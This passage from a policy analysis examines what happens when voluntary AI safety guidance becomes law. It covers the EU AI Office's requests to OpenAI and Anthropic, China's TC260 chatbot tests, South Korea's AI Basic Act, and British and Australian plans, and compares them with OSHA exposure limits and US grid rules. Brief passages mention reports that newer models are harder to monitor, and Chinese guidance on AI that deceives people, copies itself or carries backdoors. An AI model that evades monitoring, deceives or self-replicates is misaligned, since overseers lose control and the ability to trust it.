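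The Commission began using these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect them from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It left out companies it was already in close contact with. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies.

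The questions about evaluators' access concern one of the vaguest parts of the code. If the AI Office rejects some of the answers, companies will learn what "adequate" access means without anyone changing the text.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacking incidents. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

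By December 6 the Commission had still not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. California's attorney general had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier.

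The incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers the incidents. But Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", and the code applies to a model's whole life, including before release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

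The lawyers' reading would seriously weaken the code. Signatories have promised to manage risks during development, but the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act. If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, that promise is voluntary, even though it is part of a legal instrument. The Commission's reading has a problem too, because it leaves unclear what the exemption for testing would still cover. A court may eventually have to decide between the two readings.

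The code handles an event like the July attack better than SB 53 does. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, while in California an official said the hack fell below the reporting threshold. Under the code, companies must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if nobody is hurt. A company must also review its framework early if a serious incident or near miss suggests that its models' risks are unacceptable, even if the incident involved another developer's similar model. The AI Office would have received any revised framework within days, so it may know whether OpenAI rewrote its legal document after July, even though the public doesn't.

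Officials still depend heavily on what companies tell them. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, argued in an open letter in November that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. Uuk reports that the signers want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. The safety chapter's drafters had made a related request in 2025, urging the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

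### Keeping the code current

The AI Act lets the AI Office encourage revisions of the code but sets no schedule. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting asked for reviews at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. They thought a regular schedule would make the rules more predictable for companies. If the code were reviewed two years after publication, the first review would be in July 2027.

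Parts of the code can become stricter without a revision. Signatories must keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art", so a company may have to adopt a better method once its competitors have shown that it works. This should keep the requirements from becoming fixed as quickly, but it also makes them harder to define. Experts can disagree about what counts as state of the art in monitoring, and the leading companies can partly define it through their own practices.

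The Commission has also started to publish detailed interpretations of the code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, October 2026) examines one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It interprets the commitment as lawyers would a statute, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose, and turns the result into a checklist. The commitment hasn't changed since July 2025, but the checklist hardens it, mostly by making it more specific. A company that ignores the checklist will now find it harder to claim that it didn't know what the code meant.

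The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the AI Omnibus, seem to have left the code and the duties behind it alone. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that the EU postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, and banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules, which affect thousands of companies, to reduce the burden on industry. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which affect only a handful of companies, began on the date originally planned.

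### The disinformation code

The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which lets companies choose their commitments one by one, began in 2018 as voluntary self-regulation for online platforms. A stronger version, from June 2022, had 44 commitments and 128 measures on subjects such as political advertising, fact-checking, and cutting off ad revenue for sites that spread false claims. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, with effect from July 1.

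Signing the code remained voluntary after the conversion. But the largest platforms must undergo an independent audit every year, and the audits now cover the commitments they made under the code. If a platform signs up to a measure and ignores it, the auditor should report this. A platform can avoid such a report by not signing up to the measure.

Many platforms dropped commitments in January 2025, when they submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, found that the largest platforms and search engines had signed up to 31% fewer measures than in 2022. Google withdrew from all its fact-checking commitments. This doesn't mean that 31% of the work stopped. The count gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a fact-checking program, and some platforms may have dropped measures they had never carried out.

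Google's explanation is good evidence that the legal change mattered. The company told the Commission that it would leave the fact-checking commitments before the code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act. It also said that such fact-checking wasn't appropriate or effective for its services, but that objection would have applied equally well in 2022.

However, the platforms already knew that the Commission planned to convert the code when they signed it in 2022, and American politics had changed since then. On January 7, 2025, two weeks before President Trump took office, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States, where no European code applied. So a platform could abandon fact-checking for reasons unrelated to the conversion. X had left the code altogether in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company and well before the conversion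 or Trump's return.

Neither politics nor the law explains the withdrawals by itself. Meta kept its European fact-checking for the time being, which it would have had little reason to do if politics had been the only cause. If companies had been responding only to the law, they should have dropped whichever measures were most expensive to prove to an auditor, and fact-checking would not have stood out. Most likely, the conversion forced every platform to decide in January 2025 what it would accept being audited on, and politics made fact-checking easy to give up. A separate EU law on political advertising may explain other withdrawals, since Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying such ads in the EU. Without knowing each company's reasons for each measure, nobody can divide the 31% among these causes.

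Platforms joined the disinformation code while it was voluntary, then cut back their commitments as it was about to gain legal weight. This also undercuts AI Frontiers' claim that legal benefits "overwhelmingly compelled" companies to adopt earlier EU codes, including this one. Signatories of the AI code can't cut back in the same way, because they must accept or reject each chapter as a whole. A company that dislikes outside evaluation would have to leave the safety chapter and then prove to the AI Office, measure by measure, that its own methods are good enough.

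## What happened in China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia?

China and South Korea have also given AI safety guidance legal force. The United Kingdom and Australia each announced plans for binding rules but did not enact them. These two countries serve as a partial comparison group because they show what happened to voluntary guidance without the expected law.

### China's release tests

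Since August 2023, companies have had to register a generative AI service and pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public, if the service could influence public opinion. Zhang and colleagues trace this duty to Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The measures set broad goals, such as upholding socialist values and avoiding discrimination, but no thresholds for passing the assessment.

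China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set the pass marks in February 2024. Its technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), lists 31 risks. Most concern content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, copyright infringement and invasions of privacy.

Suppose a company tests a new chatbot with 1,000 questions drawn from a bank written to provoke bad answers. No more than 100 of the answers may contain any of the 31 risks. The chatbot must also refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and at most 15 of 300 that it should answer. The questions it should answer have to cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

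TC260 began turning this document into a national standard within three months. ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) dates the draft to May 17, 2024. The final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is numbered GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on November 1, 2025.

| Subject | TC260-003 (February 2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
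|---|---|---|
| Data source with illegal or "unhealthy" content | Unusable above 5% | Same |
| Training data that passes a spot check | 96% by hand, 98% by software | Same figures, now in an appendix "for reference" |
| Acceptable answers | At least 90% | Same |
| Refusals | At least 95% of questions it should refuse, at most 5% of those it should answer | Same figures, now in the reference appendix |
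| Users who keep entering prohibited material | Act after three times in a row or five in a day | Company sets and announces its own limit |
| Building on another company's model | Only if that model is on file with the regulator | No such rule |
| Chips | Assess the security of the supply chain | No such rule |
| In-house assessment report | Three signatures from responsible managers | No such rule |
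| Long-term risks | Be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself; watch for help with weapons | Not mentioned |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | No specific rule | Regular checks |
| Models that run on a user's device | No specific rule | Content checks, logs and security updates |

The numerical pass marks did not change, even though AI models improved a great deal between the two texts. The tests can still become harder, because both texts recommend that companies update their question banks at least once a month. A chatbot that scored 90% in 2024 could therefore fail a newer set of questions.

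The other changes made the national standard more specific about how to check compliance, down to which records an assessor should read and how many to sample, but less demanding about who signs the assessment and which models a company may build on. Some of the companies it covers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, helped write both texts, and DeepSeek had joined the list of drafters by 2025. That gave them an opportunity to remove inconvenient clauses, but the lists of drafters don't show who asked for which changes.

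### How a recommended standard can bind

The "T" in GB/T means that the standard is only recommended. It has force because Article 17 makes the security assessment mandatory, and officials need some way to judge it. TC260-003 tells companies to assess themselves with its tests when they file, and to submit the report. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says the document sets a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The introduction to the 2025 standard also says that the standard supports filing and registration.

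A company could presumably offer officials other evidence that its chatbot is safe, but it would have to convince them before launch. This puts more pressure on companies than the American safe harbors do. A Texas company that ignores NIST's guidance loses one possible defense if it is sued, while a Chinese company that fails its assessment cannot launch the chatbot.

Clauses that are expensive to follow or hard to check may be less binding. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated the Standardization Administration of China's standard into English and found it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given the industry's fierce competition and quick release of new models.

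### China's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a separate, non-binding document. TC260 and the country's computer emergency response team published it in September 2024 and updated it a year later. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework covers weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI, and the update added "prevent loss of control" as a principle.

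In 2025 TC260 strengthened its voluntary text on catastrophic risks and removed the subject from the text that companies use for filing. The removal changed little in practice. In TC260-003, the committee had told companies to "pay close attention" to long-term risks but had set no test or threshold, so a regulator could hardly have failed a chatbot on that basis. The committee may have kept only what it could measure. Officials may also care more about political content than about self-replicating AI when they decide whether the public can use a service.

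Chinese companies have made voluntary promises on these subjects too. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, committed to assess their models' safety before release. A new version in July 2025 added the risk of misuse in "frontier fields" and gained five more signatories. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, also published a model framework with "yellow lines" that trigger extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make frontier safety frameworks mandatory. China's guidance on catastrophic risks is still voluntary, although its binding rules specify precisely what a chatbot may say.

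### South Korea's law without fines

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that the Act covers "high-impact" AI, the safety of "high-performance" AI, and transparency for generative AI. Its safety duties for frontier models may be the first imposed by an individual country. Officials called them a world first, but the EU's duties had applied since August 2025 and California's for three weeks.

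The government's 2020 ethics guidelines had already named safety, transparency and accountability as principles. The act turns these into duties without copying the guidelines' text. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), Article 32 may require companies with high-performance systems to run a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the government. For high-impact systems, Cooley lists a user protection plan, human oversight and documentation. These duties resemble the promises about process that companies made at Seoul in 2024, but the act doesn't include their promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

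South Korea's legislature left much of the detail to an enforcement decree, which the government can change without a new act. The decree sets the threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. Cooley describes this figure as cumulative training compute. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as operations per second, but that must be a mistake, because operations per second measure a computer's speed. The Stimson Center also notes that a system that is both high-performance and high-impact is subject to both sets of duties.

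Businesses asked the government to suspend the duties. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the science ministry refused but agreed to suspend fines temporarily. When the law took effect, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reported a grace period of "at least one year" for both fines and fact-finding investigations, so it can end in late January 2027 at the earliest.

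IAPP was harsher, calling the act "all roar" and no bite. It described the grace period as "multi-year" and quoted ministry documents saying that it should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The rule on domestic agents supports this view. According to Chambers, a legal publisher, the final decree says companies must appoint a domestic agent if the ministry has fined them for ignoring its orders. No company can meet that condition while the ministry isn't issuing fines.

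The fines are small. Park (2026) gives the maximum as 30 million won (roughly $20,000), about a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. The law probably has some effect even though the fines are not yet being enforced. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess compliance before they launch a product in Korea. South Korea's rules also became more specific as they became law. Chambers reports that the final decree was more detailed than the draft and came with five official guidelines on the main duties.

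### Britain's missing bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, which IAPP quotes, Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" for the few companies that build the most capable models. After Labour took office that July, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws (UKTN (2024)). According to Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*, people had widely expected an earlier Conservative bill to make developers' voluntary commitments mandatory.

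No such bill followed. The next King's Speech, on May 13, 2026, announced 37 bills but no new regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. One of the bills would instead create "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules.

UK ministers sounded more willing to legislate after the summer's hacking incidents. In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. On December 6, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law. He also opposed making independent pre-release testing a legal requirement, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK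 AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

Reynolds's main worry was that Britain might lose access to the best models. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. That access looks fragile. Narayan told Parliament in a written statement that the government had spent weeks working with AI companies and the US government "to retain" it (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A British law couldn't compel the US government to cooperate, and the US government had already shown, through June's export controls on Anthropic's models, that it could cut off foreign users.

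However, the EU has binding rules, and the leading American developers still sell there. Britain is a smaller market with less leverage, but the EU's experience makes it hard to argue that any binding rule would drive developers away. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had published its own assessment, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), three weeks earlier. The report lists ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to access models, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action if the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

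Some of these powers may come through a different bill. On October 19, the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that further regulations and a consultation would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, ministers are seeking a power to test models while publicly opposing a legal duty for companies to have them tested.

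### Australia's guardrails

Australia came closer than Britain to directly testing what happens when voluntary guidance becomes law, because its government published a voluntary standard and a proposed mandatory version on the same day. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 5, 2024 contained ten "guardrails" for organizations that use AI. They covered accountability, risk management, data quality, testing, human oversight, telling people about AI decisions, ways to challenge those decisions, sharing information with suppliers and customers, record-keeping, and consulting the people affected.

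The proposals paper on mandatory guardrails repeated the first nine voluntary guardrails almost word for word. It replaced the tenth, on consultation, with conformity assessments, which would have required companies to demonstrate and certify that they complied with the other nine. The mandatory rules would have applied only to high-risk uses and general-purpose models, while the voluntary standard applied to every organization.

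The plan lost support during 2025. Ed Husic, the minister behind it, left the cabinet after the May election, and in August the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended pausing work on the guardrails. In December, the government decided in its National AI Plan to rely mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute instead.

The National AI Centre had already replaced the ten voluntary guardrails in October 2025 with six practices, set out in its *Guidance for AI Adoption*. The list was shorter partly because the new guidance combined several guardrails, and it also added material for AI developers. Following the guidance remained optional, and it had no equivalent of the certification that the mandatory version would have required.

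### Did voluntary guidance do better without a law?

Neither country's voluntary arrangements collapsed when the law did not appear. Britain's seem to have become stronger in practice. Most of the major developers had reportedly been slow to give the institute the early access they promised in 2023, but in October 2026 it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The arrangement is no more binding than before, though, and the companies can still withdraw that access.

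Australia's guidance became shorter and easier to use, but it is hard to say whether it became weaker overall. Companies there faced no new penalties, so codification can't be the reason for the rewrite.

Companies in both countries also expected a law for most of the period, and the Australian standard was partly meant to help companies prepare for one. A company may take voluntary guidance more seriously if it expects the guidance to become compulsory. Australia shortened its text only after the plan for a law had begun to weaken, which fits this explanation, but the government may simply have wanted to make its advice easier for small businesses to follow.

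Differences in industry limit the comparison further. Britain is home to Google DeepMind and has an institute with more than 100 technical specialists. Australia has no leading frontier developer, and it wrote its original standard for organizations that use AI, so changes to that text are weak evidence of how a company like OpenAI would rewrite its safety framework. China's government can keep a chatbot off the market and has political reasons to control what it says. South Korea's act is partly meant to promote the domestic AI industry, which gives officials a reason to be lenient with companies while the law is new.

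The developers that cooperate with Britain are also subject to laws elsewhere. For example, the EU code's rule on outside evaluation may make signatories more willing to work with the British institute. Britain's voluntary system could therefore be benefiting from foreign laws.

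## What do workplace safety, electricity and cybersecurity show about codified standards?

California's SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show whether a codified standard stays current. Workplace safety, electricity and cybersecurity have longer records. In the United States, limits on chemicals in workplace air became law in 1971, and most have never changed. Standards for running the electric grid became mandatory in 2007, and industry and regulators have rewritten them many times. Federal agencies have had to use the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which is similar to the AI RMF, since 2017, and NIST has revised it twice in that time.

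### Exposure limits from 1968

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets permissible exposure limits for American workplaces. A typical limit is the highest average concentration of a chemical that a worker may breathe over an eight-hour shift, measured in parts per million (ppm).

Most of these numbers came from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private scientific association that publishes voluntary limits. ACGIH considers only health, not whether a factory could meet a limit or afford to. OSHA notes that ACGIH's limits "are not intended to be used as legal standards".

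The ACGIH limits became legal standards anyway, in two steps. The Labor Department first applied about 400 limits from ACGIH's 1968 list to government contractors. Then the 1970 act that led to OSHA's creation gave the agency two years to adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus" standards for employers in general, without hearings or public comment. The contractor limits now counted as federal standards, so OSHA could adopt them in 1971 without having to prove that any of the numbers was right. It added about 25 limits from a national standards body on the same terms, according to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014).

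In August 1971, OSHA also reissued the rule with its own tables of numbers and no reference to any ACGIH publication, according to *Senco Products, Inc*, a decision by OSHRC, the commission that hears disputes over OSHA citations. After that, ACGIH's revisions to its own list would not change the law unless OSHA changed its tables.

Congress expected OSHA to update the standards. A Senate report called it essential that they be "constantly improved and replaced" as knowledge grew. But OSHA could use the shortcut for only two years. Since then, it has had to publish a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one.

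The courts also raised the amount of proof OSHA needs. In 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a cut in the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm because OSHA hadn't shown that workers faced a "significant risk" at the old level. OSHA now usually estimates how many workers would fall ill over a 45-year career, and treats one extra death per 1,000 workers as clearly significant. It must also show that employers have, or could develop, the technology to meet the new limit, and that the cost won't threaten the industry's existence. OSHA has to meet all these requirements to replace any of the 1971 limits, which were adopted without them.

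### The attempt to update 428 limits at once

By 1988 OSHA had completed only 24 health standards for individual substances. It calculated that reviewing the chemicals already in use would take decades at that pace, so it tried to set limits for hundreds of them in a single rule. It again started from ACGIH's list, this time the 1987–88 edition.

OSHA reviewed more than 2,000 studies and surveyed 5,700 firms. Its final rule, issued in January 1989, lowered 212 exposure limits and added 164 for chemicals that had none. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 683 deaths a year.

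Both industry groups and unions sued. Some companies argued that OSHA had lumped too many substances together and left too little time for comment. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, argued that the limits were too weak and that employers didn't need four years to comply. The lawsuits challenged 23 of the 428 limits.

In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428 of OSHA's new chemical exposure limits. Judge Fay wrote in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (1992) that the statute did not prevent OSHA from covering many substances in one rule, but that each limit had to "stand independently" on its own evidence. For most chemicals, OSHA had found studies showing harm below the old limit and then applied a safety margin. The court wanted OSHA to estimate the risk from each chemical and explain each margin. It also wanted OSHA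 to show that the limits were feasible in each industry, not just in broad sectors.

The AFL-CIO had sued for stricter limits, but the court's decision left it with the ones from 1971. Its safety director, Margaret Seminario, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning was "not incorrect" but that the outcome was "extreme and unfortunate". She thought the court should have left the unchallenged limits in place.

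OSHA went back to enforcing the old limits in March 1993. In *Air Contaminants* (1993), the notice that formally restored them, OSHA said it still believed many were out of date and didn't protect workers enough. Some of the 25 states and territories with their own workplace safety programs kept the 1989 limits or equivalent ones, because federal law allows these programs to be stricter.

A smaller attempt also failed. In 1995 OSHA and a federal research institute picked 60 priority chemicals, which OSHA narrowed to 20 and then to seven. After several years of analysis, it proposed no new limits for any of them. Companies had already voluntarily reduced exposures to some, and completing the analysis for the others would have taken too much of the agency's money and staff.

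As of 2014, OSHA had exposure limits for about 470 substances, while an industry association estimated that roughly 8,300 chemicals were in significant commercial use. Only about 30 substances had comprehensive standards, which add duties such as air sampling and medical checks. With few exceptions, the other limits had not changed since OSHA adopted them in 1971.

### One solvent, two limits

The federal limit on workers' exposure to the industrial solvent n-hexane, for example, is 500 ppm, while ACGIH's voluntary limit is 50 ppm, according to OSHA's *Hexane (n-Hexane)*. California's legal limit is also 50 ppm.

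The solvent damages the nerves in the arms and legs. Workers first lose feeling in their hands and feet, and their muscles may then weaken. Symptoms can take months to appear, so a worker may keep breathing the vapor until some of the damage is permanent. NIOSH's *n-Hexane* reproduces OSHA's 1989 explanation, which cites nerve damage at concentrations between 210 and 500 ppm. OSHA concluded that the 500 ppm limit was inadequate and cut it to 50 ppm, but the court's decision restored the old limit.

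Suppose the air in a factory averages 300 ppm of n-hexane over every shift. That is six times the voluntary limit, and researchers have found nerve damage at this level. The employer would be well within the legal limit in a state that uses the federal standard, but would be breaking the law in California.

The voluntary limit hasn't changed quickly either. ACGIH already recommended 50 ppm in the late 1980s, and the current entry dates from 1996. One correction, which OSHA had already written, would have closed the gap, so yearly changes in the science don't explain why the legal limit fell behind.

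OSHA's old limits do less harm than they might because the agency acknowledges they are inadequate. It publishes them beside the California and ACGIH limits and encourages employers to consider those alternatives. Chemical suppliers must also list the ACGIH limit on a product's safety data sheet. Employers therefore see the current voluntary limit, even though OSHA can enforce only the old one.

### The electric grid after 2003

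In 1968, after a major blackout in the Northeast, the American electricity industry founded a council to coordinate reliability. For decades, its operating rules were voluntary. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees and shut down, a utility's alarm software failed, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The two governments investigated jointly, found that companies had violated several of the voluntary rules, and recommended making such rules mandatory.

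Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards for the electric grid in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), formerly an industry council, develops the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether they become law in the United States. A company can face a fine of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

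Under the procedure used for most of the time since then, a team of industry experts drafts a standard and publishes it for comment. Utilities, generators, large customers and other groups then vote on it, and it needs a weighted two-thirds majority to pass. If NERC's board adopts it, FERC can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem, but it can't write one itself.

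An industry that votes on its own duties has a reason to keep them light. FERC warned in 2006 that it wouldn't accept a "lowest common denominator" standard based on the weakest existing practice. In March 2007, it approved 83 of the first 107 standards and ordered improvements to 56 of those. It held back the other 24, largely because they left important requirements for regional organizations to fill in. SB 53 has a similar difficulty.

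The approved standards became mandatory in June 2007, and NERC kept revising them. The standard on trees near power lines is now in its fifth version. FERC approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards in January 2008 and version 5 of them in November 2013. Revision was so quick that version 4 never took effect. In 2013, FERC also let NERC retire 34 requirements that did little for reliability.

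The grid standards changed much more slowly to address cold weather. In February 2011, freezing temperatures disabled many power plants in Texas and the Southwest, and investigators recommended better protection for equipment. NERC issued voluntary guidance. Ten years later, another storm cut power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses. FERC approved mandatory winter preparation standards in August 2021, and they took effect in April 2023. The industry had kept revising its existing standards throughout that time, but it had not added an expensive new requirement.

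The mandatory standards made enforcement possible. Florida Power & Light, for example, agreed to a $25 million settlement over a 2008 blackout, while the companies that broke the voluntary rules in 2003 faced no fine under them. It is harder to tell whether the standards prevented blackouts, because failures on the scale of 2003 are rare and two decades without a repeat is weak evidence. Companies also had good reason to trim their trees after 2003 whether or not Congress acted.

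### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014 for operators of critical infrastructure such as power plants and hospitals. Like the AI RMF, it lists outcomes and lets each organization set its own risk tolerance.

In May 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to manage cybersecurity risk with the framework "or any successor document", but the order set no minimum score. A White House review the following year rated the cybersecurity programs of 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk. The review came too soon to measure the order's effect, but it shows that an agency could be required to use the framework and still have poor security.

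Ohio instead created a safe harbor in a law that took effect on November 2, 2018. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1354.02 Safe harbor requirements* (2018), a business can claim an affirmative defense if it creates, maintains and complies with a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The defense applies to lawsuits in which the plaintiff claims that poor security led to a data breach.

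The law also gives businesses that rely on a listed framework one year to conform to a final revision after the publisher issues it, according to *Section 1354.03* of the Ohio Revised Code.

NIST published version 2.0 on February 26, 2024. The new version extended the framework to organizations of every kind and added a sixth function, "Govern", much like the AI RMF's function of the same name. An Ohio retailer with a program based on version 1.1 therefore had until February 26, 2025 to update its program.

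If hackers stole the retailer's customer data a month after that deadline, its old program might no longer support the defense. The retailer could argue that the program still "reasonably" conformed because the two versions have much in common. That argument would be weak if nobody in its management was responsible for cybersecurity, because the new function covers that responsibility.

Codification doesn't appear to have stopped NIST from revising this framework. Version 1.1 came out in April 2018, 50 months after the original, and version 2.0 followed 70 months later. The second interval was longer, but version 2.0 was also a much larger revision, and two intervals can't establish a trend. NIST had released a draft of version 1.1 before the 2017 order made the framework compulsory for agencies, so only version 2.0 was developed entirely under that requirement.

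### Is rulemaking itself getting slower?

In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, the law professor McGarity (1992) argued that OSHA's trouble with exposure limits was part of a general problem rather than an unusual failure. Agencies usually make rules by publishing a proposal, inviting comments and issuing a final version. McGarity thought this once simple process had become "increasingly rigid and burdensome" since the 1970s, or "ossified" (hardened like bone).

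McGarity blamed all three branches of government for making rules harder to issue, but especially the courts. Judges had started to take a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning, so agencies had to assemble enormous records before issuing a rule. The White House added reviews and cost-benefit analyses, and Congress added more procedures. He expected agencies to regulate less, take longer, abandon more proposals and look for ways around the process, such as informal guidance.

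*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked these predictions against the records of the Interior Department, which regulates subjects from mining to endangered species. The paper covers 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules from 1950 to 1990, and compares the years up to 1975 with the later, supposedly ossified years.

| Measure | Through 1975 | From 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Almost 89% | Almost 88% |
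| Finished within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Time to finish 90% of rules | About a year | About two years |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period. Rules took longer, but only 17 in the dataset took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was "mixed and relatively weak". Some of the extra time may have been useful, since the longer proposals suggest that agencies were explaining themselves more fully.

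Other studies also found little sign of ossification. Yackee and Yackee's *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up at first, though this effect could fade or reverse for older proposals. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 environmental rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

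Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the 2012 study had left out the slowest part of the process, the work agencies do before they publish a proposal. He cited a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules that took an average of four years before the proposal and another year and a half after it. He applied that ratio to the Interior Department and suggested that a rule finished two years after its proposal had probably taken more than seven years in total. This is a rough guess, because a routine hunting regulation is unlikely to need as much preparation as a limit on toxic air pollution.

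His stronger objection is that an average can hide the problem. He thinks ossification affects the roughly one hundred rules a year with major economic consequences, but not most rules, which are uncontroversial. He acknowledges, however, that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of those major rules.

OSHA's experience supports Pierce on this point. The agency proposed its update of 428 limits on June 7, 1988 and issued the final rule 226 days later. By the measures in the Interior Department study, that would count as a fast and successful rule, because the researchers checked only whether a final rule appeared. The seven chemicals that OSHA analyzed in the 1990s wouldn't appear in such data, because the agency gave up before proposing anything. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they couldn't test for proposals agencies never made.

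The research doesn't support the claim that every rule stops changing once it becomes law. But a binding limit on frontier AI would probably be the kind of controversial, expensive rule that worries Pierce. There is less evidence about such rules, and it is less encouraging.

### Why the three cases differ

| | Exposure limits | Grid standards | Cybersecurity Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes a revision | OSHA | Industry experts, through NERC | NIST |
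| Who else has to agree | Nobody, but opponents can sue | Industry voters, NERC's board and FERC | Nobody |
| Evidence needed | Significant risk and feasibility, for each chemical | Enough to persuade the voters and FERC | No legal minimum |
| What companies gain | Little, if they have to pay for new equipment | Protection from other companies' mistakes | Better guidance, and a possible legal defense in Ohio |
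| Result | Most limits unchanged since 1971 | Frequent revision, with slow action on cold weather | Two new editions since 2017 |

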